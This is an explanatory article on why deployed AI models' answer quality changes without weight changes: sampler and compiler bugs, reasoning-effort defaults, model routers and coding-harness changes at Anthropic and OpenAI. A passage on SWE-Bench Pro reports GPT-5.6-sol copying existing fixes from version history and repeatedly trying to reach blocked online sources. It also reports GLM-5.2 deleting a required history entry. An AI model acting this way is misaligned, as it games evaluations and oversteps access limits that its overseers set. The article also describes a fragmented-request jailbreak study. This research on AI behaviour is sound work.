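The workaround had been hiding a second, deeper fault. To save time, the server used an operation called approximate top-k, which finds most of the highest-probability tokens without sorting the full list. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this operation sometimes returned completely wrong results. Once the new code went into service without the workaround, those results reached users.

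### What approximate top-k should do

Chern, Hechtman and colleagues designed the algorithm at Google because exact selection was slow on the chips of the time (*TPU-KNN*, 2022). *Faster Approx. Top-K* (Samaga, Yerram and colleagues, 2025) reports one test on a TPU in which exact selection of the largest 2% of a model's internal values took 27 times as long as the matrix multiplication that produced them. The approximate version took 9 times as long as the multiplication. That test did not involve choosing tokens, so the ratio for Claude's sampler may have been quite different.

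The algorithm has two stages:

1. It divides the list into buckets and keeps only the largest item in each.
2. It sorts the items it has kept and returns the first k.

An item in the true top k goes missing if a larger one lands in the same bucket. With L buckets and items spread at random, the chance of losing the item ranked r is approximately

1 - (1 - 1/L)^(r-1)

With 1,000 buckets, the second-ranked token has a 0.1% chance of going missing and the 50th has a 4.8% chance. The chance is zero for the top-ranked token (r = 1), because it is always the largest in its bucket, so a working version could not have lost it. According to the documentation for JAX, Google's library for this kind of code, the default target is to find 95% of the true top k on average, and the missing 5% should come mostly from the bottom of the ranking. Anthropic had accepted the approximation expecting errors only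 among improbable tokens.

### A five-token example

Suppose a model with a five-token vocabulary has to continue "The capital of France is". The temperature is 1 and top-p is 0.99. The third column shows how often a correct sampler picks each token, and the last shows what happens if the top-k step drops "Paris".

| Token | Model's probability | Correct sampler | Sampler without the best token |
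|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 90.0% | 90.5% | 0% |
| "the" | 5.0% | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| "a" | 3.0% | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| "Lyon" | 1.5% | 1.5% | 15.0% |
| "located" | 0.5% | 0% | 5.0% |

The correct sampler adds up probabilities from the most likely token down until they reach 99%. The first three tokens total 98% and the fourth brings the total to 99.5%, so the sampler drops "located" and rescales the rest. The faulty sampler starts with only the last four tokens, which total 10%, so rescaling makes each ten times as likely. It now needs all four to reach 99%, so top-p no longer removes "located".

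Setting the temperature to zero would not help, because the sampler would pick "the", the most likely token left. The answer might still be correct if it continues as "the city of Paris", but an answer that starts with "Lyon" is probably wrong from there on.

If the most probable token has probability p, losing it multiplies the probability of every other token by 1/(1 - p). At 90% the factor is 10, and at 99.9% it is 1,000. The fault therefore distorts the distribution most when one token is almost certain, such as a closing bracket in a line of code. Batching differences, by contrast, change a greedy answer only when two tokens are nearly tied.

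### Finding and repairing the bug

The compiler bug was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. The bug's behavior changed with the operations that ran immediately before or after it, and even with whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's test program for the bug gave wrong results on TPUs but correct results on a CPU.

Anthropic first saw the problem on Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the new code from that model on September 4. It then noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fit the same pattern and withdrew the code from that model on September 12. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there too as a precaution.

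As a permanent fix, Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with the exact version and moved some other operations to fp32. During the investigation, engineers had found that exact top-k no longer carried the heavy performance penalty it once had. The company accepted what it called a minor loss of efficiency but gave no figure. It also began working with Google's compiler team on the bug itself.

Replacing the sampler's approximation with an exact calculation can also slightly change Claude's output, because the exact version may include or exclude different tokens near the top-p cutoff. Developers who tuned top-p on the old sampler chose a value that partly reflected the approximation. Anthropic advised that some users might, in rare cases, benefit from adjusting their top-p value.

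Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, criticized the published test program for only printing its results. An automated test would compare them with the right answer and raise an alarm if the bug returned.

### Which users got faulty answers

| Fault | Models | Anthropic's own services | Bedrock and Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4 | Affected | Bedrock: at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests; Vertex AI: under 0.0004% |
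| Improbable tokens | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Affected, on TPU servers | Not affected |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Affected, on TPU servers | Not affected |

Fewer than four in a million Claude requests on Vertex AI went to the wrong servers, so a company using Claude there would have had little reason to notice a problem. A customer using the same model through Anthropic's own service could have had a very different experience that month. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind quoted by InfoQ, wondered whether running Claude on three kinds of chip was worth the effect on development speed and customer experience.

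Anthropic became less certain about which models the compiler bug had affected. On September 9, its status page listed Sonnet 4 among them, and on September 12 it added Opus 3. The September 17 report confirms only Haiku 3.5 and describes Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 as possibly affected. It doesn't give how often the bug affected any of the three models.

Anthropic published no scores showing how much worse the answers were. Its own tests had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

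No one has published a measurement of whether the faults changed Claude's refusals or other safety behavior. A sampler that drops the most probable token could remove the usual opening of a refusal when the model is most certain to refuse. The model might then refuse in other words, or it might comply. The same fault could also turn a compliant opening into a refusal. Anthropic normally runs safety evaluations before a deployment, but the report gives no results from them for the affected servers, so the size and direction of any effect are unknown.

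### Server load and users' suspicions

Many users suspected that Anthropic had made Claude worse on purpose to save money, for example by quantizing the models. The company denied this, writing, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." It attributed the problems entirely to the bugs.

Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, acknowledged in comments reported by InfoQ that the company had struggled with capacity during much of July and August. A chip shortage would give a provider a reason to serve a cheaper version of a model, but it is not evidence that Anthropic did so, and the three faults explain the main symptoms without that assumption. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, remarks that complaints about declining models are often unfounded, which made this confirmed case notable.

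Anthropic's denial concerns its intentions, but efficiency played a part in all three faults. A speed optimization produced the improbable tokens, approximate top-k was used to save time, and a change in how Anthropic distributed traffic turned a small routing error into a large one. Users who blamed cost-saving for worse answers may therefore have been partly right, even if they were wrong about the company's motive.

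The compiler bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, and batch size depends on how many people are using the service, so load could have affected who got a bad answer. Users who found Claude worse at a particular time of day could have noticed a real pattern, even though Anthropic had not chosen to lower quality at that hour. The company has not published hourly error rates that would confirm or rule this out.

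Customers have few ways to check such a denial. Hacker News commenter deepdarkforest believed that the decline was unintentional but objected that Anthropic gave no rate for the compiler bug. The commenter also pointed out that customers can document an outage or a slow response but have no comparable way to prove that answers have become worse. Kellogg appreciated the technical detail but felt that it was only the minimum level of transparency and that Anthropic owed users more. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* repeated that the company never intentionally degrades its models and traced a later decline to changes outside the API.

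### ChatGPT's nonsense answers in February 2024

OpenAI had a similar failure that was earlier and more visible. Gizmodo reported that ChatGPT began producing nonsensical text on February 20, 2024, and that users posted screenshots of it. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the problem to an optimization whose kernels gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations. As a result, the model chose slightly wrong numbers for its tokens, and those numbers stood for unrelated words. OpenAI did not disclose how many conversations or which models were affected.

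Seven minutes after announcing an investigation, OpenAI announced that it had identified the issue, and it reported normal operation about seven and a half hours later. Anthropic deployed its routing fix 30 days after the routing error began. ChatGPT's answers were obviously gibberish, while most of Claude's faulty answers were still readable and some users never received one. Less visible failures may be more common. Among the resolved silent faults that Gu and colleagues collected from open-source serving engines, the most frequent symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked valid but scored worse on standard tests.

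## Reasoning effort and automatic model selection

Providers can deliberately change the quality of a model's answers by changing how much reasoning it generates first. Most current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and an effort setting influences its length. Some services have also chosen the model for the user, so the same question could go to different models on different days.

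### How a model responds to an effort setting

The serving software can pass the effort level to the model in its input. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to follow effort keywords in the system prompt. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude's servers also write the level into the prompt. Changing the level therefore changes the text the model reads, and the server can't reuse the KV cache it built for the old version. In Anthropic's example, switching from medium to low made the server process 3,546 tokens again.

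A model has to learn in training what each level means. For Inkling, an open model, Thinking Machines Lab put an effort value in front of the model during reinforcement learning and charged a cost for each token. In simplified form, the training rewards

P(correct) - c × (number of tokens)

where c is the cost per token. Suppose c falls as the effort value rises, and 10,000 more tokens of thinking would raise the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 90%. At a cost of 0.000005 per token, the extra thinking costs 0.05 and gains 0.1, so it pays off. At 0.00002 per token it costs 0.2, and the model does better to stop. After many such problems, the model thinks longer when it sees a high effort value.

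Moonshot AI penalized Kimi K3 for exceeding a token budget on each problem. DeepSeek trained specialist models with different length penalties, then trained DeepSeek-V4 to imitate them. Sun and colleagues point out that these methods mostly teach a model how long to think, so the training doesn't guarantee that a higher effort level will do better on every problem.

Software enforces a hard token limit whatever the model is doing, whereas effort is "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", according to Anthropic's *Effort*. Qwen3's software interrupts the reasoning when it reaches a budget. Claude's API has a limit called max_tokens, which covers thinking and answer together, so at high effort Claude may use up the limit on thinking and leave its answer unfinished. At lower effort levels, Claude also makes fewer and shorter tool calls, although the effort level barely changes the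 length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies.

Claude also decides whether a request needs any thinking. Anthropic introduced this feature, called adaptive thinking, with Claude Opus 4.6 and describes it in that model's *System Card* (2026). At high effort, Claude thinks on most requests that benefit from it, and at low effort it skips thinking on simple tasks. Even at the two highest effort levels, Claude may skip thinking when it only has to process the result of a tool call, and it tends to think less per request as a conversation grows longer.

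The wording of a prompt can also affect how much a model thinks. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message to encourage thinking, or a sentence asking for a direct answer to discourage it. An operator who edits a system prompt for some other reason could therefore change the amount of thinking even if the effort setting stays the same.

### Levels and defaults

The available levels vary between models, even among those from the same period.

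| Model | Effort levels |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max |
| GPT-5.6 | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max |
| Inkling | none, low, medium, high, max |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | none, low, high, max |
| Kimi K3 | low, high, max |
| GLM-5.2 | none, high, max |

Most Claude models default to high effort, but Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium. A developer who moves an application from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without specifying a level therefore gets a lower one. GPT-5.2 defaults to "none", according to the forum user's table mentioned earlier, so an application that switches providers can go from extensive reasoning to none. People who use the Claude app can see the default more easily, because Anthropic marks each model's recommended level in the menu.

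The same effort level name can also stand for different amounts of reasoning in different models. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, and advises developers to test them again instead of keeping their old setting. Settings in client software may also not do what their names suggest. *Thinking / Reasoning*, part of Docker's documentation for its tool for running AI agents, explains that choosing "none" for an OpenAI model older than GPT-5.6 only switches off the tool's own setting. OpenAI's default still applies, so the model may still reason.

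In ChatGPT, changing the reasoning level can change the model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), paid users who choose any level from Instant to Extra High get GPT-6 Sol, while those who choose the next option, Pro, get GPT-6 Astra, under a change introduced on October 7, 2026. Moving between the levels below Pro changes only how long GPT-6 Sol thinks.

### How a higher score hides lost tasks

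Sun and colleagues tested whether a model that solves a task at low effort still solves it at higher effort. They ran eight models on four benchmarks, keeping the tasks, prompts and surrounding software the same. Two benchmarks consisted of mathematics and science questions. The other two involved longer tasks and gave the model tools. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, and in SWE-Bench Pro an agent repairs software. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models failed some tasks at their highest effort level that they had solved at their lowest.

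Overall scores don't show such losses because a change in score reflects only the difference between tasks gained and lost. When Inkling went from low to medium effort on the science questions, it gained 21 and lost 5, for a net gain of 16. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to xhigh effort on Terminal-Bench, it gained 5 tasks and lost 8, so its total fell from 76 to 73. Refusal flips in the quantized models canceled out in the same way.

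These losses don't prove that more thinking made any particular task harder, because each model had only one try at each Terminal-Bench task per effort level. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving every task at low effort and a 90% chance at high effort. On 89 tasks, switching to high effort would on average gain about 16 solved tasks and lose about 7, even though it improved the model's chances on every one. Chance could also easily produce an 8-to-5 split like GPT-5.6-sol's. Sun and colleagues ran a further test with four tries per task and found that such reversals were about as common as chance would predict.

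The science questions have a similar problem. A question counted as solved if the model answered it correctly in at least one of four tries. The questions are multiple choice with four options, so random guessing would solve 68% of them by this rule. Lucky guesses at low effort may explain some of the five questions that Inkling lost.

Despite these doubts, a higher effort level doesn't guarantee success on a task that a lower level solved last time, which matters in practice because a user normally runs a task once. The effect of effort on Terminal-Bench totals also varies.

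| Share of tasks solved | none | low | medium | high | xhigh | max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% | not tested |
| Kimi K3 | not offered | 77.5% | not offered | 80.9% | not offered | 73.0% |
| Inkling | 42.7% | 31.5% | 29.2% | 36.0% | not offered | 37.1% |

Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 10 points, so the drops at the top for GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi K3 could be noise. The rise for GPT-5.6-luna is too large to be noise.

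Higher effort costs more even when it isn't needed. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh, because the model thought longer and took more steps, each of which required it to process the growing history again. Turning reasoning off doesn't always save money. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every level, running it with reasoning off cost more than four times as much as running it at low effort, and took an average of 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

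### Effort and refusals

More thinking can help a model notice that a request is harmful. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split each of 100 plainly harmful requests into two to four fragments and scattered them through the text of a book. No fragment stated the whole aim, and the final instruction asked the model only to describe the complete procedure based on the inserted facts. To refuse, the model had to put the fragments together and recognize the harmful request.

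Researchers ran gpt-oss-120b at three reasoning effort levels. They counted a response as safe unless a judge model gave it the top score for fulfilling the prompt's harmful aim, so the safe group includes partial answers as well as refusals.

| Safe responses from gpt-oss-120b | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments alone | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| Fragments in a text of 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |
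| Average over all text lengths tested | 27.0% | 64.6% | 80.4% |

At its default setting, the same model gave safe responses to at least 98% of the requests when they appeared in one piece, even in long texts. The gap therefore comes from harmful aims that the model has to infer. To find out why, the researchers examined the written reasoning of the smaller gpt-oss-20b. In texts of 16,000 tokens, low-effort reasoning averaged 311 characters, and in 72.7% of cases the model assembled the request without recognizing it as harmful. At high effort, the reasoning averaged 3,884 characters and that share fell to 13.0%.

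An operator who lowers the effort level could therefore weaken a model's safety behavior without changing its weights. Microsoft Azure made this kind of change by accident in August 2025, when its old version of vLLM ran every gpt-oss-120b request at medium effort. Based on the averages above, the rate of safe responses to this type of attack would have been about 16 points lower for users who had asked for high effort. Math tests revealed the error, but nobody has published a measurement of its effect on refusals.

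The reasoning effort results come from two open models in one family and from an attack designed to require the model to draw inferences. They can't show how strongly reasoning effort affects safety for plainly worded requests or for the larger commercial models. At higher effort, about one in five responses was still unsafe.

### Shortcuts and collisions at higher effort

More effort can also make a model more likely to take a shortcut. In SWE-Bench Pro, an agent fixes a bug that human programmers have already fixed, and the project's version history can contain their solution. Sun and colleagues recorded how often GPT-5.6-sol read that solution instead of working one out. They then removed the history, limited internet access to a list of approved software sources, and ran the same 44 tasks again.

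| GPT-5.6-sol | Low effort | Xhigh effort |
|---|---|---|
| Read the existing solution | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Solved the task, history available | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| Tried to find the solution online, history removed | 9.1% | 68.2% |
| Solved the task, history removed | 59.1% | 59.1% |

Higher effort appeared to make the model a better programmer when the history was available, but its score was the same at both effort levels without it. Kimi K3 still improved without the history, from 54.5% at low effort to 70.5% at max. Reading a file in the project isn't necessarily misconduct, but GPT-5.6-sol also kept trying to look up answers online when the network rules blocked it, far more often at higher effort. A developer who tests only at low effort would see far fewer of these attempts.

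Models also checked their work more at higher effort, but the checks didn't always match what the task required. In one case, GLM-5.2 had to remove sensitive material from a project. At maximum effort, it ran more checks but also rewrote the project's history, deleting an entry that the task required it to keep. Its run at a lower effort level passed.

Thinking time is a hazard when the surroundings keep moving. In *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) had eight models guide an agent through simulated city streets with pedestrians and vehicles. The simulation kept running while a model decided what to do next. The researchers counted collisions during thinking separately from those during movement, on 36 crowded routes.

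| Average per route | Default effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions while thinking | 34.3 | 56.1 |
| Collisions while moving | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| All collisions | 40.7 | 62.0 |
| Routes completed | 94.1% | 94.8% |

Collisions while the agent was moving fell slightly, which suggests that the models chose somewhat better actions, but longer response times gave pedestrians and vehicles more time to run into the agent. Claude Fable 5.1 advanced 1.69 meters per decision at medium effort and 1.88 at the higher level, while its response time rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds. Completion rates did not reflect this problem because an agent could reach its destination after dozens of collisions.

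The agent had no separate fast controller to move it out of the way while the model was thinking. Some robots have one, so these results don't predict their collision rates. They do show why a safety test of a real-time system has to include the thinking delay. At default effort, collisions fell to 3.3 per route when the researchers paused the simulation during thinking.

### OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT's thinking time

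Many ChatGPT users never choose an effort level, so OpenAI's default determines how long the model thinks. On September 17, 2025, the company added a control for GPT-5's thinking time and made a setting called Standard the default. This moved Plus subscribers to a faster setting unless they chose Extended, the new name for their previous default.

On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time. It meant to lower two settings, Standard and Light (the fastest option, available to Pro subscribers), because it had seen that users preferred faster responses. The update also lowered the Extended setting by mistake. On February 3, OpenAI made another small reduction to Standard, and the next day it restored Extended to its earlier level.

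For 25 days, people who had asked for longer thinking got less of it under the same label. OpenAI described the January reductions in a release notes entry dated February 4. An OpenAI employee wrote that users had pointed out the drop in Extended, and that the company had shortened the defaults to reduce waiting, not to save money. OpenAI therefore reduced Standard deliberately and Extended by mistake.

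OpenAI says it periodically adjusts default thinking times based on experiments, and that the times aren't comparable between models. It gave no figures for how much the reductions lowered token use or accuracy. It also didn't report whether they affected refusals, which seems worth testing given the gpt-oss results. Other providers adjust defaults too, as Anthropic did with its coding tool Claude Code in March 2026.

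### The rise and withdrawal of the GPT-5 router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, it included a router so that users would not have to choose. The router examined each question and sent it to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Unlike the router behind the misrouted Claude requests that month, this one was meant to choose between different models.

The day after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the router had broken and been out of service for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable. Some questions that needed the reasoning model hadn't reached it, though neither model had become worse. On August 12, OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking".

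When it worked, the router increased the use of reasoning. The technology news site The Decoder reports that, by Altman's figures, the share of free users who used reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. This made the service more expensive to run and many answers slower.

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for users on its free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. After that, they got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected "Thinking". OpenAI said that these users preferred the standard chat experience. A source quoted by WIRED, whose report The Decoder summarizes, gave the commercial reason that automatic switching had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, and said that reasoning models could take minutes to answer. Both explanations could be true, since users who dislike waiting may leave. If free users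 returned to their earlier habits, fewer than 1% of them would have kept using reasoning.

The router's withdrawal in December also raised a safety question, because the router had been sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. The Decoder describes the change as the loss of this safeguard and reports OpenAI's reply that GPT-5.2 Instant scored as well as or better than the company's reasoning models on most safety benchmarks. OpenAI had already begun sending such conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant in October 2025 to give quicker answers. If OpenAI's test results hold up in real use, the December change therefore probably mattered less for these conversations than the router's removal alone would suggest.

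Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching for longer. OpenAI moved it into a settings menu in March 2026 and retired it for them on September 14, although ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons. Usage limits can also change the model. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant Mini for people who had reached their GPT-5.5 Instant limit. The model list didn't include it, so users couldn't select it to compare its answers with those of their chosen model.

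## Changes to prompts, conversation history and client software

A coding agent such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex combines a language model with client software, called a harness, that lets the model read and edit files and run commands. Before every step, the harness assembles the text that the model receives: the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and a record of the work so far. A change to any of these can alter the agent's behavior even if the model's weights and servers stay the same.

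Developers change client software far more often than they release models. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.5 to 18 releases a week for five open-source coding clients, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for two older programming tools. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* runs from version 2.1.116 on April 20, 2026 to 2.1.277 on September 18, an average of just over one version number a day, though it skips some numbers. Some clients install updates automatically. Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that users usually blame the model when their results get worse after an update.

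### Three changes to Claude Code

Users complained throughout March and April 2026 that Claude Code had become worse. In its report of April 23, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code, which also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. Applications that called Claude's API directly were not affected.

| Change | In effect | Models | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter waits |
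| Bug that cleared earlier reasoning on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Cheaper return to idle sessions |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Shorter answers |

From March 26 to April 7, a user could have both lower effort and missing reasoning. Between April 10 and April 16, none of the changes was active. The reasoning bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so two people using the same model on the same day could have very different experiences.

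Anthropic set the default effort level to high when it launched Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February. Some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but was much faster on most tasks. The client sends the effort level with each request, so Anthropic only had to change that value to change the default.

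Anthropic announced the new default of medium effort in a dialog box. When users complained, it added a notice at startup and made the setting easier to change, but most people stayed on medium. On April 7, Anthropic restored high effort as the default. It later chose xhigh as the default for Opus 4.7.

In early April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team wrote on Hacker News, as bcherny, that medium was the best balance of intelligence, speed and cost for most users. One person, whom the dialog box had evidently not reached, replied that they had not known about the change until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day of work to it.

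Cherny was replying to a user whose analysis estimated that Claude's thinking had dropped by about 67% by late February, before the default changed. He gave two possible explanations. On February 9, Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to think. It had also stopped displaying the model's thinking, which removed it from the transcripts saved on users' computers. Anyone measuring thinking from those transcripts could therefore find a large drop even if the model was thinking as much as before.

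### A bug that erased earlier reasoning

The reasoning bug came from an attempt to save computation. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation history, so that the reasons for earlier edits remain available to the model on later turns. The server caches the conversation but deletes the cache after a period of inactivity, so when a user returns after more than an hour, the server must process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided to reduce that work by leaving out old reasoning.

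Claude Code was supposed to discard older reasoning once, when the user came back after a long break, and then resume sending the full reasoning history. Instead, it had the API discard all but the most recent block of reasoning on every later request.

In a simplified example, a user asks Claude to repair a shop's billing program, and Claude writes one block of reasoning per turn.

| Turn | User's request | Claude's new reasoning | Earlier reasoning Claude should get | Earlier reasoning it gets |
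|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix the rounding on invoices | A: the tax report uses the shared rounding function, so leave it alone | None | None |
| 2 (after a 90-minute break) | Fix the receipts too | B: old receipts must keep their totals, so change only new ones | A | A |
| 3 | Add a discount | C: subtract the discount before tax | A, B | B |
| 4 | Tidy up the duplicate rounding code | D: depends on what Claude still knows | A, B, C | C |

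Nothing is missing on turn 2, because A is the most recent block. On turn 3, A disappears. By turn 4, the history still contains Claude's edits and the results of its commands, which show that the invoices and receipts have their own rounding code, but it no longer contains the reason. Claude may move the rounding into the shared function and break the tax report. Or it may study that function again and reach the same conclusion as on turn 1, which would look like pointless repetition to the user.

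The problem was worse if the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, because the client treated the message as a new turn and dropped even the reasoning behind the unfinished step.

The bug also made the server do more work. A server can reuse its cache only up to the first point where the new text differs from the old. Suppose the commands, file contents and edits on each turn come to 20,000 tokens. Without the bug, the server could reuse its results for the first two turns on turn 3 and process little more than the new message. With the bug, A disappears from near the start of the conversation on turn 3, so the server has to process the rest of the first two turns again, about 40,000 tokens. On turn 4, B disappears, and the server has to process turns 2 and 3 again, about 40,000 more.

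An optimization meant to make one request cheaper made all later requests more expensive, because they had to process text again instead of reusing it from the cache. Anthropic believes that these cache misses explain why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The company took more than a week to find the cause and released the fix on April 10.

### One line in the system prompt

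Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which helps on hard problems but uses more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the model's release, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline, and the company released the prompt with the model on April 16.

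During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect, using a broader set of tests than before. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the line on April 20. It has not said what that test measured, or whether the drop is relative or in percentage points.

Anthropic does not explain why a limit on prose would make code worse. The text between tool calls may also serve as working notes. The model rereads it on every later step, and 25 words may be too few to record a command's result and the remaining work. The instruction also applied to older models that did not tend to write at length as Opus 4.7 does. Anthropic has since added guidance for its developers to restrict such changes to the model they are meant for.

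The 3% figure covers only the prompt change. Anthropic published no scores for the reasoning bug, which probably did more damage in the sessions it affected. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, cites the head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in code quality based on defects, security problems and how many tasks Claude completed. Nolan doesn't say which tasks the team used or how it combined these measures, so it is hard to know how much of the drop came from the changes to Claude Code.

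Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. That is weak evidence of a decline, since the older Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 51% and 50%.

Some users suspected that Anthropic had made Claude Code worse to save scarce computing power. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, but said the problems had specific technical causes. Efficiency still played a part, as it had in the 2025 faults, since all three changes were meant to reduce waiting, computation or output. Anthropic has said that it never intentionally degrades its models, but in the case of the effort setting this claim covers only the model itself, which was unchanged. The company knowingly chose a default that scored slightly lower in its own tests.

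### The same weights in different clients

Controlled experiments show that how a client handles conversation history can have a much larger effect than 3%. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on the same 169 software repair tasks with two configurations of one client, keeping the weights and serving setup the same. The model could read only 20,480 tokens at once, so file contents and test logs soon filled that space.

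The control configuration kept the full history and stopped when it no longer fit in the context window. The other began shortening old tool results when the window was half full. It kept the four newest results whole and cut the middle out of older ones. It also corrected a few predictable mistakes in commands and warned the model when it was repeating a failed command.

| Result on the 169 tasks | Full history | Shortened history and warnings |
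|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 43 | 72 |
| Average share of required tests repaired | 28% | 49% |

Lewis also got improvements with three other models, without adjusting the rules for them. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the difference almost disappeared, because the full history usually fit. The experiment can't separate the effect of shortening from that of the warnings. Many tasks also came from the same software projects. After a correction for this, the increase from 43 to 72 solved tasks was no longer statistically significant, but the increase in repaired tests was significant.

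*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) supports the main result. Across 176 combinations of model, task set and client design, managing the conversation history helped most when the context window was small, mainly by keeping runs from failing when they filled the window.

Removing text can therefore help or harm an agent, depending on what the client removes. Lewis's rules cut old command output and left the model's replies intact. The Claude Code bug kept the tool results and discarded the model's reasons for its actions.

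The client also affects how a model works. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), Opus 4.7 running in a generic client made 37.0% of its edits with a dedicated editing tool and much of the rest with general shell commands. In the Claude Code setup, it made 92.4% of its edits with the dedicated tools.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding client, on 50 repair tasks, using the same model throughout. Later releases showed no statistically significant increase in tasks solved, but used nearly twice as many tokens. Changes to the code that communicates with the model and the code that manages the conversation history most often accompanied a decline. Each of the 50 tasks is worth 2 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a drop as small as the one Anthropic found.

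### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about Codex in October 2025. The complaints had increased around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on September 15. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the Codex team found no single large problem that explained a steady decline, but did find several smaller ones, some in the client and some on the servers.

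| Finding | Size or effect reported |
|---|---|
| Older hardware gave worse results | "Slight"; no figure |
| Repeated summaries of a conversation lowered performance | Worse with each summary; no figure |
| A sampling bug made answers switch languages | Under 0.25% of sessions |
| The model deleted and recreated files after a failed edit | Some user reports; no figure |
| The model retried slow tasks with longer and longer time limits | A few example sessions |
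| The servers repeated login checks unnecessarily | Up to about 50 milliseconds per request |
| The software added two line breaks around the tool descriptions | No effect on performance |
| Two months of prompt edits | No decline in tests |
| Web search switched on | No decline in tests |

Codex's conversation summaries are the closest parallel to the Claude Code bug. When a conversation has nearly filled the context window, the client asks the model to summarize it, clears the history and starts again with the summary as the first message. OpenAI calls this compaction. If the conversation fills the window a second time, the model may summarize its own summary, and any detail the first one left out is permanently lost. The team changed the software to avoid summaries of summaries and added a warning that long conversations can make the model less accurate.

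A growing share of sessions reached the point where the client used compaction to clear the history, so average results could get worse even if nobody changed the software. Users were also connecting more outside tools to Codex, and the team advised them to keep their setups small. OpenAI attributed the complaints to a combination of these shifts in use and the individual faults.

The language bug came from constrained sampling, which restricts the model's choice of tokens so that its output fits a required format. A mistake in the code produced sequences of tokens unlike those the model was trained on. In Tibo's example, an explanation of a program starts in English and changes to Korean partway through. Thai words had similarly appeared in Claude's answers two months earlier, but the cause was different.

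The line breaks changed the text that the model received on every request that described tools, but the team found no effect on performance. One sentence added to Claude Code's prompt did have a measurable effect, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to its consequences.

### A client fault that the search missed

After the October investigation, Codex still had a client fault that slowed down the programs the agent ran. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, John Zachary Fitch traced it to a security precaution that had reached users on October 1, 2025. He reported the fault on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

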